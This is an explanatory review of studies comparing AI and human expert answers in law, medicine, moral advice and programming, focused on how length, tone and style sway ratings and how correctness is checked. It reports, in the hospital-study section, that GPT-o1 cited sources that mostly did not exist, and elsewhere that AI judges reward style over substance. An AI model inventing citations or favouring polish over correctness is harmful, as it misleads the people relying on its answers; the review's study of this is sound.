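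Extra effort is less likely to keep human experts ahead of AI now than it was in 2025. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had the top score, 70.9%, on the test that Patwardhan and colleagues created. If the law professors had spent an hour on each answer, they might have beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro but still lost to a current model.

### Physicians judging researched answers

In the hospital study by Ben Shitrit and colleagues, the people who wrote the human reports did have time for research. The study, at Soroka University Medical Center in Israel, had two stages. In the first, five physicians each took five difficult cases from their own practice to three AI systems: GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and OpenEvidence, a medical search tool. They could ask up to ten questions per case and knew which system they were using. In the second, each physician submitted five new cases and received four unlabeled reports on each.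 Three came from the AI systems and one from a person trained in reviewing medical literature, who had searched for the evidence by hand.

The physicians showed no sign of rating AI lower when they knew they were using it. Their median satisfaction with its reports was 4 out of 5 in both stages. This isn't a clean test of blinding, because the cases also changed between stages and the physicians had written the prompts themselves only in the first.

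The human reports scored slightly higher on reliability, new information and clarity in the blinded stage, but this is weak evidence. On new information, for example, the median was 4 for the human reports and 3 for the AI reports. The three differences come from five physicians, 25 human reports and an eight-item questionnaire, and two were barely statistically significant. The overall scores did not differ significantly, though a study of this size could have missed a real difference of up to about half a point.

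This does not contradict the law result as directly as it may seem to. The physicians scored each report separately, so two reports could both get a 4. If they had been forced to choose between the two, a slight preference might have produced a lopsided win rate. The studies also differ in several ways that could each have helped the human side:

- The physicians asked about particular patients whose cases had sent them to the medical literature, while most of the law questions covered standard first-year material.
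- The human authors were trained in the task and could consult any published source, while the professors wrote from memory in a few minutes.
- The hospital study standardized style more thoroughly than the law study, which only set a target length for the AI and tidied the formatting.
- The physicians were the recipients of the reports, while the professors were choosing on behalf of an imagined student.

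The AI systems were also older than those in the law study. Effort is a plausible explanation for the difference, especially since physicians also won easily at the German drug information service, where they had more time. But neither medical study isolates the effect of effort.

In the hospital study, the physicians' ratings also did not reflect invented citations. About 65% of the sources cited by GPT-o1 did not exist, yet the physicians were no less satisfied with its reports. OpenEvidence cited only real sources, but the physicians did not rate it higher for that. Across the AI reports, satisfaction was only weakly and inconsistently related to citation quality. Ben Shitrit and colleagues did not check whether the medical advice was right, so a report with invented sources may still have given sound advice. But a reader can't tell that a reference is fake without looking it up, so experts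 who all judge by reading will tend to miss the same fakes and agree as much as they would if the sources were real.

To find out how much effort matters, researchers could have the same professors answer the same questions twice, once in three minutes and once with an hour and a library. Blinded judges would compare each set with the same AI answers. If the AI kept its lead over the researched answers, haste could not explain that lead. If the lead shrank, researchers would need to know whether the extra time had improved the legal content of the professors' answers or only made them longer.

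## Whether the preference survives matching for length and tone

Researchers have three ways to separate the appeal of an answer's length and tone from the appeal of its content. They can have the AI match the length and tone of the human's answer, adjust for length and tone statistically after collecting the ratings, or rewrite each answer in the other's style and have people rate every version.

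### Constraining the AI to the human's length and voice

Researchers who constrain the AI first measure how long the human answers are, whether they use lists or the first person, and how much sympathy they express. They put these limits into the prompt, often with a sample answer to imitate. Then they compare the AI and human answers pair by pair and replace any AI answer that misses the target. They check each pair because the averages can be equal even when no pair matches, as when the AI always writes 100 words while the humans write 50 words half of the time and 150 the other half.

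Setting a maximum length does not make answers equally long either. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. GPT-4's first answers were much longer than the students', so the researchers told it to stay under 600 characters. Its final answers still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students. Even its shortest answer, at 331 characters, was longer than the students' average.

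Aharoni and colleagues stopped there on purpose, because they wanted GPT-4 to write much as it does for ordinary users. That suits a study of how people react to chatbots as they are, but it leaves length as a possible explanation for the result. The law professor study had a similar problem. Its AI systems wrote to a target length, but length still predicted the judges' choices.

Tighter limits can also put the AI at a disadvantage. A model with only 50 words has to leave things out, and if its answer is rated lower, the reason may be a limit that the human writer never faced. Researchers can avoid this by letting the AI write without a limit and choosing human texts that resemble its output. Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain did this in a small study that Dolan (2026) describes in *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*. They had a customized GPT-4 write a therapist's side of conversations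 about depression and anxiety, then found transcripts of real therapy sessions with a similar length, topic and complexity. When 84 graduate students in clinical psychology read three texts of each kind without labels, they rated the AI's higher for empathy, professionalism and factual correctness.

Length is unlikely to explain that result, but tone is still a good explanation. The AI's text was polished and uniformly supportive, while the therapists' words came from live sessions, where people hesitate and repeat themselves. Three transcripts is also a small sample, and the ones that happened to resemble the AI's text may not have shown the therapists at their best.

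Voice is harder to match than length because nobody has a complete list of what makes up a voice. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, gave GPT-4 one reply by the newspaper columnist it was competing with, and little other instruction. One example can convey length, formality and the usual order of an argument, but probably not much more. Training a model on a writer's collected work, as researchers have done with fiction, is a stronger method.

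### Adjusting for length and tone afterwards

Statistical adjustment leaves the answers as they are. For each pair, researchers record which answer the rater chose, how much longer the AI's answer was, and how much warmer it was according to coders who don't know the source. They then fit a logistic model, which predicts the odds of a choice:

log-odds of choosing the AI = *s* + *b* × (difference in length) + *c* × (difference in tone)

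The model uses the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that the rater chooses the AI's answer divided by the chance that the rater doesn't. The source term, *s*, is the AI's remaining advantage when the two answers are equally long and equally warm.

Suppose the AI's answers are usually twice as long and one point warmer on a five-point scale. The model estimates *s* at 0.25, *b* at 0.55 for each doubling of length, and *c* at 0.30 for each point of warmth. For a typical pair the log-odds are 0.25 + 0.55 + 0.30 = 1.10, which is a win rate of 75%. If both differences are set to zero, the log-odds are 0.25 and the win rate is 56%. (These numbers are invented.)

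The 56% is a prediction about pairs of equal length, so its reliability depends on how many such pairs the data contain. The Reddit study had few. A model fitted to those answers would have to extrapolate to equal length from pairs in which one answer is several times longer than the other.

A larger sample with more overlap would fix that, but it would not help when an answer is longer because it is better. Suppose raters ignore style and give one mark for each relevant point, and every point takes 40 words to make. If the AI makes five points in 200 words and the human makes three in 120, the AI leads by two marks. Because length is exactly proportional to the number of points, an analysis that controls for length will also remove the real difference in quality and find no advantage for the AI.

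Statisticians call this overadjustment. The adjusted figure still correctly shows whether the AI makes more good points in the same number of words, but it is the wrong figure for judging which source gives better advice.

Adjustment can also remove too little. Any aspect of style that the researchers don't measure is counted in *s* as if it were substance. If they adjust for length but not warmth, the AI still gets credit for its warmth. An adjusted win rate can therefore contain errors in both directions, and the output doesn't show which is larger.

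Researchers can partly fix this by having experts count the relevant points in each answer and adding that count to the statistical model. The length term then measures the effect of extra words that add no relevant points. But the count gives a life-saving warning the same weight as a minor tip, and counting errors make length look more important than it is, because longer answers also tend to contain more of the points the experts missed.

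#### An orthodontic example

Overadjustment is possible in Ozcan and Allaf (2026), *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, which compared three AI models and included no human writers. Three orthodontists, who did not know which model wrote each answer, scored answers to 60 invented patient messages on six qualities, including empathy, accuracy and comprehensiveness. In English, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average score, at 4.04 out of 5, against 3.86 for GPT-4o and 3.85 for Claude Opus 4.5. Its answers were also about twice as long, averaging 547 words, compared with 288 for GPT-4o and 265 for Claude Opus 4.5.

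Controlling for length turned Gemini's 0.19-point lead over Claude into a 0.07-point deficit. Its leads on empathy, comprehensiveness and personalization were no longer statistically significant. Ozcan and Allaf conclude that the original differences mainly reflected length.

They also note that Gemini's longer answers covered more of the question and gave more context and more concrete examples, which might explain their marks. Much of that is substance. Comprehensiveness was one of the six qualities the orthodontists scored, and its correlation with length was 0.84, so controlling for length removes much of what the rubric was meant to reward. The adjusted comparison is also rather artificial because it sets all three models at their combined average of about 367 words, which is far shorter than Gemini usually writes and far longer than Claude does.

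The orthodontists don't seem to have been rewarding length alone. Claude's Turkish answers were nearly as long as its English ones, averaging 250 words against 265, but scored 0.29 points lower. Something other than length must explain that gap, perhaps the quality of the Turkish or the raters' expectations of it.

#### Style control on public leaderboards

Public chatbot rankings use the same kind of adjustment on a far larger scale. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, visitors type in a question, read answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for one. The site ranks the chatbots with a Bradley–Terry model, which is related to the logistic model above. It assigns each chatbot a strength and uses the difference between two strengths to predict the vote.

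In August 2024 the site's operators introduced style control, which adjusted the ranking by adding terms for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. Length had by far the largest effect on votes. Some small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers dropped in the ranking, including GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. In 2025 the site made the adjusted ranking its default.

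This is a sensible default for a ranking that developers have reasons to game, because it takes away the easiest way to win votes. But the operators acknowledged that length may go along with quality, in which case style control penalizes models for being thorough. Every adjustment has this kind of weakness. The original style terms covered length and layout but not tone, so a model could still gain from flattery. The ranking also compares only AI models, so it can't show how much of the AI advantage over human writers is due to style.

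### What extra words do by themselves

Researchers can learn more about the effect of length by changing it on purpose. They can pad an answer with words that add nothing and randomly assign each reader to the original or the padded version. A difference in ratings then can't come from extra content.

In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), Goldberg and colleagues tested whether length affects how people rate scientific peer reviews. They took ten reviews of ten papers and made a longer version of each without changing its underlying content. The raters were 458 people who had reviewed other papers, or overseen reviews of them, for NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. Those who read the longer versions gave significantly higher scores for quality than those who read the originals.

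The raters were specialists in the right field, judging a kind of text they write themselves, so expertise doesn't prevent people from rewarding useless length. The appeal view needs this to be true. However, the raters had been working on other papers, and someone who doesn't know a paper well may find it hard to tell padding from a real comment. The effect might be smaller among law professors reading about first-year contract law, because they know what a complete answer contains.

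Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024) found a similar preference among 75 lawyers and law students in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*. The researchers wrote two acknowledgments of debt, which are short legal documents admitting that money is owed. One had about 200 words and the other about 250, and both met the requirements of Czech law. When asked to score each document for correctness, 34 participants scored the longer one higher, 9 scored the shorter one higher, and 32 scored them equally.

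This is a less pure test than the padded reviews, because the longer document described the origin of the debt in more detail and with a clearer structure, so a lawyer could reasonably prefer it. But the instructions defined correctness in terms of legal requirements and coherence, and some participants may have counted thoroughness as correctness.

The purpose of the experiment was to study labels. Half of the participants saw the short document marked as AI-generated and the long one marked as human-crafted, and the other half saw the reverse, although people had written both. The average correctness scores were:

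| | Labeled as AI | Labeled as human |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter document | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| Longer document | 4.44 | 4.87 |

Because both documents appear under both labels, the effect of the label can be separated from the effect of the document. Changing the label from AI to human raised the shorter document's score by 0.50 points and the longer one's by 0.43. The longer document scored 0.44 points higher than the shorter one under the AI label and 0.37 higher under the human label. A false label therefore affected scores about as much as the choice of document did, which is a good argument for blinding. The same design can also separate the effects of substance and style.

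### Rewriting each answer in the other's style

In the full version of this method, each question has four answers: the human's advice and the AI's advice, each written in both the human's style and the AI's. Here are some invented average ratings on a five-point scale.

| | Human style | AI style |
|---|---|---|
| Human substance | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| AI substance | 3.5 | 4.1 |

An ordinary blinded comparison includes only the human's advice in its original style, rated 3.2, and the AI's, rated 4.1. The other two ratings make it possible to separate the effects of style and substance on that 0.9 lead. Putting the human's advice in the AI's style raises its rating from 3.2 to 3.8, and the AI's advice also rates 0.6 higher in the AI's style (4.1) than in the human's (3.5). In either style, the AI's advice rates 0.3 higher than the human's. Style therefore accounts for two thirds of the AI's lead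 and substance for one third.

The raters in this example do recognize better advice, but they would still score the human's advice in the AI's style (3.8) above the AI's advice in the human's style (3.5). That pair is especially useful if raters choose between answers instead of scoring them, because one answer has the better advice and the other has the more appealing style.

The effects won't always add up so neatly. If the AI's advice in its own style scored 4.5, style would add 0.6 points to the human's advice and 1.0 to the AI's, perhaps because headings help only when there is a lot to organize. The extra 0.4 is an interaction, which means it comes from the combination of advice and style, not from either alone. With the same number of ratings for each version, the margin of error on an interaction is twice as wide as on the style effect, so measuring the interaction as precisely takes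 four times as many ratings.

To keep the comparison fair, no rater should see more than one version of the answers to a question, since people who notice the same advice twice will start comparing the wording. Every version should also be a rewrite, because if two of the four are originals, clumsy rewriting will lower the scores of the other two and look like an effect of style. The rewriter therefore needs to paraphrase each original answer without changing its style, as well as produce the versions in a different style.

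#### Checking that the substance stayed the same

The method depends on the rewriter changing only the style. A computer score for similarity of meaning won't establish this, because "take it with food" and "don't take it with food" are nearly identical texts. People with knowledge of the subject have to compare the content:

1. Before the rewriting, experts list every claim, reason, recommendation and warning in the original answer.
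2. Other experts, who haven't seen the original, make the same list from the rewritten version.
3. Someone who doesn't know which list came from which version marks every item that is missing, new or changed.
4. If a version fails, the researchers repair it and check it again, or they drop all four answers to that question. Dropping just one would leave the remaining versions with a different mix of questions.

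Some changes will be hard to classify as style or substance. "I'm sorry you're in pain" adds warmth without making a claim, but "don't worry, this is common" adds a fact and a forecast. Expressed confidence is part of style, yet changing "this may be infected" to "this is infected" gives the reader different information. An AI rewriter may also correct a mistake in the human's answer without being asked, and the study would then count a change in substance as a change in style.

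Length causes the most trouble because a 200-word answer with ten separate points won't fit into 50 words, however good the rewriter. The padded reviews show that lengthening a short answer is easier, since anyone can add words without adding content. Researchers can still swap tone and layout while letting each answer keep roughly the length its content needs, but then they can draw conclusions only about tone and layout.

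The researchers also need to check that the style changed. They can compare each version's measured features with real examples of the style it is meant to imitate, and ask a separate group to guess whether a human or an AI wrote it. If people can still identify the AI's advice after it has been rewritten in human style, the rewriting was incomplete.

### What the studies of moral advice found

Several studies of moral advice have tried to match the answers, probably because few people agree on which answers are right and many strongly suspect that raters are responding only to eloquence. Aharoni and colleagues showed 286 American adults all ten of their pairs, each with one answer from GPT-4 and one from a student, without saying that a computer had written any of them. The GPT-4 answers were somewhat longer. For each pair, participants chose which answer was more intelligent, more trustworthy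 and so on, or stated no preference.

Across the ten pairs, participants on average picked GPT-4 as the more intelligent writer about three more times than they picked the student. The margin was about two pairs for agreement and about one for virtue. The selection favored the students, because the researchers used the best answers from a class of 68 but gave GPT-4 only one attempt at each question.

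*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, the published reply to this study, attributes the preference to the wording. If that is right, the wording's appeal did not come from warmth, because participants saw no clear difference in compassion or emotion. GPT-4 had its largest leads on intelligence and rationality. Formal prose could produce that pattern without any better reasoning.

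The answers on the armed robbery show how hard it is to tell substance from style. The student wrote that the robber "hurt an innocent man" and did it to feed an addiction. GPT-4 wrote that he violated the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy" and that the drug money would continue a cycle of addiction and harm. Both mention the victim and the drugs. GPT-4 may have identified the principle at stake, which would be substance, or it may have used a grander phrase for the same thought. To support the second reading, a study would need to find that the students' reasons do about as well as GPT-4's when both are in GPT-4's prose.

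#### Competing with a columnist

Undergraduates writing a few sentences for a class are not a strong comparison group. Kwame Anthony Appiah, a professor of philosophy and law, writes The Ethicist, the *New York Times* advice column on moral problems. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the column's.

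Meincke and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example, used 20 dilemmas from the same column. These were published after the version of GPT-4 they tested, so it couldn't have learned his replies to them in training. In a pilot, 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, 69 business students and 100 people recruited online judged the advice without labels. Some rated single pieces of advice for usefulness from 1 to 7. The others saw both answers to a dilemma and chose the more useful one.

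GPT-4's 0.11-point lead in the ratings was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.48). In direct choices, however, people preferred GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. People recruited online chose it 59.6% of the time, experts 55.5%, and business students 51.3%. The expert result is too imprecise to be useful, because only 11 experts made choices and their true rate could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

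These two findings are compatible. In standardized units, the interval for the ratings runs from 0.16 in Appiah's favor to 0.30 in GPT-4's. If ratings are normally distributed, GPT-4 would have the higher-rated answer in about 45% of pairs at the first limit and 58% at the second. A rate of 57% is inside that range, and the ratings were too imprecise to detect a preference of that size.

The larger main study suggests an even smaller preference. In it, 212 people saw both answers unlabeled and chose GPT-4's advice 53.7% of the time. Again, ratings were slightly higher for GPT-4, but the difference was not significant.

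The table shows why we can't conclude that GPT-4 lost most of its advantage once it had to write like its opponent.

| Study | AI system | Human writers | Raters of unlabeled answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharoni and colleagues | GPT-4 | Undergraduates | 286 American adults | AI ahead on 7 of 10 qualities, no clear difference on 3 |
| Dillion and colleagues | GPT-4o | The Ethicist | Americans | AI slightly ahead |
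| Meincke and colleagues, pilot | GPT-4 with a sample reply | The Ethicist | Ethics experts, business students, people recruited online | Ratings about equal, AI chosen 57% of the time |
| Meincke and colleagues, main study | GPT-4 with a sample reply | The Ethicist | 212 people recruited online | Ratings about equal, AI chosen 53.7% of the time |

The human writers, the raters and the questions changed along with the style. The AI's lead is large against students and small against Appiah, whether or not there was an attempt to match his voice, so the skill of the human writer may explain more than the matching does. Meincke and colleagues note that an earlier study without a sample reply produced results similar to their pilot's. It would have helped to have the same kinds of people also judge GPT-4's ordinary answers to the same 20 dilemmas.

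They also acknowledge that participants judged the advice and its delivery together, and they ask for future work that separates the two. Content may have mattered in four dilemmas, where people who had read both labeled answers were less inclined to choose the AI than people who had only said in advance whose advice they would want. In those dilemmas, Appiah gave clear directions about what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. The researchers noticed this afterwards, so it is more a lead for further research than a finding.

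#### Making the AI sound human

*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) is the closest study to a rewriting experiment on moral questions. The researchers collected answers to 60 dilemmas from people and from two early GPT-3.5 models. New participants read the answers, guessed whether a person or an AI wrote each one, and said whether they agreed with its yes-or-no verdict and with its reasons. They agreed more with the AI on the hardest dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five, and more with humans on questions with no moral stakes.

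The researchers then had a GPT-3.5 model rewrite the older model's answers to be shorter and to include typing errors, following human examples. The rewritten answers matched the human ones in length and number of errors. People still identified the source more often than chance, but their accuracy fell from 64% to below 60%. In the hardest dilemmas they no longer favored the AI.

Garcia and colleagues think this probably shows that the quality of the language affects how acceptable a moral judgment seems, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Only the newer model had a statistically significant advantage in the hardest dilemmas, and the researchers rewrote only the older model's answers. The older model had an uncertain lead before the rewriting and no clear lead after it. The significant difference they report is between three sets of answers, including one from the newer model, so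 it can't isolate the effect of rewriting.

Other results from the same study suggest that style does not explain the preference. In the original answers, length, typing errors and use of the first person did not predict whether participants agreed. The rewriting also did not change the preference for human answers on questions without moral stakes. Half of each agreement score came from the yes-or-no verdict, which is pure substance, so the score may be less sensitive to style than a quality rating.

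The rewriting may also have changed the reasoning. In the original answers, the word "appropriate" was a sign of AI authorship because the AI tended to repeat the question's wording. After the rewriting, the signs included "save," "sacrificing" and "killing," which are typical of arguments that weigh lives against each other. These words may already have been in the original answers and become useful clues only once the more obvious one was gone. Or the shorter answers may have kept the calculation and lost the qualifications. Independently listing the reasons in each version would have shown which explanation was right.

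### Has anyone tested all four combinations?

There is no clear published example of people rating all four combinations of human or AI substance with human or AI style. Garcia and colleagues had three: human answers, AI answers, and AI answers in a human style. They lacked human answers in an AI style, which would show directly how much a person's advice gains from the AI's style. Meincke and colleagues had two, the columnist's own replies and GPT-4's advice in something like his style.

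This design would be fairly practical to run. With Aharoni and colleagues' ten questions, it would need only 40 texts. If each of their 286 participants had read one answer to each question, each of the four combinations would have received about 715 ratings. Ten questions are too few to represent moral advice in general, and the expert checking would take longer than the rating, but both problems are manageable.

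Researchers have come closer using AI models as judges. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test from 600 research ideas taken from scientific papers. An AI model produced 15 versions of each idea. Some were supposed to change only the style, for example by making the idea wordier or more confident. Others changed the substance by adding useful information, removing support for the idea or introducing a flaw in its logic. A few changed both, which completes two squares like the one above. One combines plain or overconfident style with sound or flawed logic, and the other combines plain or wordy style with ordinary or richer content.

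The AI judges did poorly, giving the higher score to the idea with better substance in only 50.4% of pairs. When the weaker idea was presented more persuasively, they favored the stronger one 55.4% of the time. Ties counted as failures, so a judge that scored at random would get less than half right, which makes these rates slightly better than they seem. When Ji and colleagues added a component that described an idea's style to the judge and warned against rewarding it, the two rates rose to 75.9% and 89.9%.

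That is a problem for anyone who uses AI judges in place of people, as the law professor study did to rank further models, but it doesn't show that people would make the same mistakes. The test also has the usual difficulty separating length from substance. Its wordy version is meant to keep the same substance, but the instructions for producing it call for "additional detail," and a judge that credits relevant detail isn't necessarily making a mistake.

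## Whether the preferred answers are more often correct

Rewriting experiments can show what raters respond to, but not whether the answers they choose are correct. To find that out, experts have to check whether each answer is correct without knowing which one the raters preferred. Researchers can then compare the experts' judgments with the raters' choices for each pair of answers.

### How experts adjudicate an answer

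The first step is to split each answer into claims small enough to be judged right or wrong. A reply about a urinary tract infection might recommend a urine test, name an antibiotic, give a dose and say when to come back. At least two experts independently check each claim against a reference, such as a clinical guideline or a statute. They should not know who wrote the answer.

The experts also need a list of what a good answer should contain, preferably written before they see any answers. Without one, an answer that contains three true statements but omits a vital warning gets full marks. Some omissions matter far more than others, so the list should also include how much harm each one could do.

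Agreement between the experts shows how much the verdicts depend on who gives them. As with the law professors, some agreement is due to chance, so researchers often report kappa, which allows for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two experts each mark 90% of claims as correct, they would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5, which is half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The experts can settle their disagreements by discussion, or a third expert can decide. Discussion favors whoever argues more forcefully, so it helps to keep a record of the original verdicts.

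How often raters chose the correct answer can be a misleading figure, because a rater who looks only at polish can score as well as one who judges substance. In an invented example, only the AI's answer is right in 60 pairs and only the human's is right in 20, and the AI's answer is always more polished. A rater who always picks the more polished answer is correct in 60 of the 80 pairs, or 75%. Another rater, who judges the substance and gets it right three times in four, has the same score.

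| | Correct choices when only the AI is right (60 pairs) | Correct choices when only the human is right (20 pairs) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater who follows polish | 60 | 0 | 60 of 80 |
| Rater who judges substance | 45 | 15 | 60 of 80 |

Both raters choose the correct answer 75% of the time. They differ most clearly in the pairs where the human is right, so a study should report those pairs separately.

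### How style can affect a correctness score

When an expert grades a whole answer for correctness, the score can partly reflect the answer's style. Fluent, orderly prose suggests that the writer knows the subject, so the expert may check it less closely than a reply with typing errors. A confident tone can have the same effect.

Having experts check one claim at a time reduces the problem, especially if they see claims from many answers in mixed order. It also helps if someone else first restates each claim in plain, uniform language. The restatement has to keep any expression of doubt, as in a rewriting experiment. Someone should still check the advice as a whole, since two drugs may each be a sensible choice but dangerous together.

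### Programming answers in 2023

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) is an early study that measured both preference and correctness. The researchers put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, to the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. Two of them labeled its answers sentence by sentence, using the accepted human answer, official documentation and tutorials as references. On the first 20 answers, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.45. They discussed the disagreements, tightened their definitions and eventually reached 0.83 on a new set of 20. They then divided the remaining answers between them, so most answers had only one checker, who knew that ChatGPT had written them.

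The study found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. The most common kind of error was misunderstanding the question. The sample deliberately included as many obscure questions as popular ones, and ChatGPT made errors in 58% of its answers to the obscure questions and 45% of its answers to the popular ones.

Twelve programmers, nearly all of them students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with the human ones on up to eight of the questions. The answers had the same formatting and no labels showing their source, and the programmers could run code and look things up. They preferred the human answer in 65% of the 56 comparisons and ChatGPT's in 35%. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% contained errors, so they chose a faulty ChatGPT answer in about 27% of all comparisons.

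The 77% is weak evidence that people preferred ChatGPT's wrong answers to its right ones, because ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly. Someone who picked its answers at random would have picked a wrong one 62.5% of the time, and with only about 20 choices in ChatGPT's favor, 77% is not clearly different from that.

If the programmers' comparisons were spread evenly over the eight questions, they chose ChatGPT more often when its answer was wrong (about 15 times out of 35) than when it was right (about 4 times out of 21). That difference could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that they were avoiding the wrong answers.

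However, the programmers preferred the human answers overall and rated them 4.41 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's. Ten of the twelve named correctness as a main reason for their choices. They also identified ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time, so some may have rated it lower because it came from ChatGPT.

The way answers were checked limits what the study can show about mistaken preferences. An answer counted as incorrect if it contained a single wrong sentence, even if the rest of it solved the problem. Kabir and colleagues also used the human answers as a reference instead of checking them in the same way, so the study has no comparable error rate for humans. The 27% also leaves out any cases where the programmers preferred a faulty human answer to a sound one from ChatGPT.

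### Medical answers scored by physicians

Medical studies more often have experts score an answer's correctness as a whole than check each claim. *MedBot vs RealDoc* (Weber, Noll and colleagues, 2025) used 103 questions from an online advice service for rare lung diseases. It compared physicians' original replies with answers from GPT-4, which had access to documents on the diseases, and BioMistral 7B, a small open medical model. Four other physicians scored every reply without knowing that AI had written any of them. They rated correctness from 1, for grave mistakes that could affect the patient's health, to 5, for answers that fully met current medical standards.

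| Average score out of 5 | GPT-4 | Physicians | BioMistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.24 | 3.70 | 3.25 |
| Comprehensibility | 4.38 | 4.02 | 3.64 |
| Relevance | 4.22 | 3.72 | 3.38 |
| Empathy | 3.57 | 2.98 | 2.84 |

The evaluators did not choose a favorite, so the study cannot show how often the preferred answer was less correct. Style could also have influenced the correctness scores, because the same physicians read each whole reply and scored it on all four qualities. GPT-4 scored higher than the human physicians on every quality, by similar amounts. Its replies may have been better in every way, or a good general impression may have raised all four scores.

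BioMistral's scores are some evidence that the evaluators could tell correctness from warmth. It scored about as high as the human physicians on empathy, with no statistically significant difference, but clearly lower on correctness. But its answers were also harder to understand, so clarity could still have influenced the correctness scores.

In two older comparisons, human physicians' answers were both preferred and more accurate. One was at the German drug information service. The other was the Chinese study of autism questions where, as Weber and colleagues note, the physicians' answers scored highest on accuracy, although ChatGPT's did better on empathy.

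### Harm and omissions in NOHARM

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had experts rate possible medical actions instead of finished answers, so the experts judged what was correct without seeing an answer's prose. The benchmark has 100 cases based on real requests for advice that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. The researchers asked eight AI models for good and bad suggestions on each case, merged the duplicates and had physicians review the result. This left 4,249 actions in a standard format, such as "Diagnostic: order complete blood count."

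Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. It is an error to leave out an action that scores 7 or more, or to recommend one that scores 3 or less. Actions with scores in between could reasonably be recommended or left out. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating. On the actions they considered appropriate or inappropriate, the three ratings fell within a three-point range 95.5% of the time. That rate is high, but falling within three points is a looser test than exact agreement, and the figure is not adjusted for chance agreement.

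An AI grader then matched the recommendations in each answer to the list. Its agreement with physicians who did the same matching (kappa 0.80) was about the same as the physicians' agreement with each other (kappa 0.78).

In tests of 20 leading general models and four AI tools that search medical sources, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error, depending on the system. Recommending nothing would have produced such an error in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

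The omissions matter for preference studies because readers can't notice what is missing unless they know it should be there. A rater comparing two answers may spot a missing test if the other answer mentions it, but not if both leave it out. Harmful recommendations can also be hard to spot. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of her cancer drug and wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that beat the law professors, advised going ahead cautiously with protective medication. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one, though both answers are orderly, specific plans.

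#### Physicians on the same test

In a randomized experiment, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six of the cases. They did better with AI help than with conventional resources alone, but even with that help they scored below many AI systems working by themselves. This is evidence that AI has an advantage in substance, at least over generalists on questions they would normally refer to a specialist.

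The scoring may have exaggerated that advantage. The grader often counted an action as missing if the writer had only implied it, and a doctor may see no need to spell out routine follow-up. The list of actions also began with AI suggestions, so a good idea that only a human had might have earned no credit. Wu and colleagues repeated the grading with models from different companies, but this mainly tests whether a grader favors models from its own company. AI graders could still treat human and AI writing differently.

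There is some evidence that AI graders are less accurate on human-written mathematics than on AI-written mathematics. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *RealMath-Eval* that Gemini 3 Pro's average squared grading error was 2.96 on real students' solutions and 1.24 on AI-written ones. Two human graders gave the same score 82% of the time, so an unclear marking scheme doesn't explain the problem. Gemini's incorrect scores were often too high, so they would not necessarily put human writers at a disadvantage.

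NOHARM's grader also had to decide only narrow questions, such as whether an answer recommends a particular blood test. These are much easier to settle than how good an answer is overall. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), another project on harm in medical AI, cites a study in which AI judges' overall scores showed almost no agreement (an alpha of 0.042, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

NOHARM has no data on which answers people prefer, but in the experiment, the physicians often left out appropriate recommendations that the AI had given them. If they had included everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the AI's advice alone. Some may have been saving time, so this doesn't prove that they failed to recognize good advice. A direct test would take fairly little work, since the answers already have scores. Researchers could show pairs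 of answers to blinded physicians and count how often they preferred the more harmful one.

Researchers could extend the law professor study in a similar way. For the questions with a clear answer, contracts experts from outside the group could list the relevant points of law and check every answer against the list. If the professors had usually chosen the human answer when it was the only correct one, that would be much better evidence of their legal judgment than their agreement with one another.

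### Diagnosis with a known answer

Some tests need no raters because the correct answer is already on record. Microsoft AI, in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), announced one such test of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents to diagnose patients. The system starts with a short description of a case, asks questions, orders medical tests and then gives a final diagnosis. Warmth and polish can do little to affect the score, which depends on whether that diagnosis matches the recorded one.

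On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83.2% of the time and generalist physicians 36.1%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency department cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. The physicians could use reference materials. The tests MAI-DxO ordered would have cost a third to a half as much as the physicians' tests, so its higher accuracy did not come from ordering every test.

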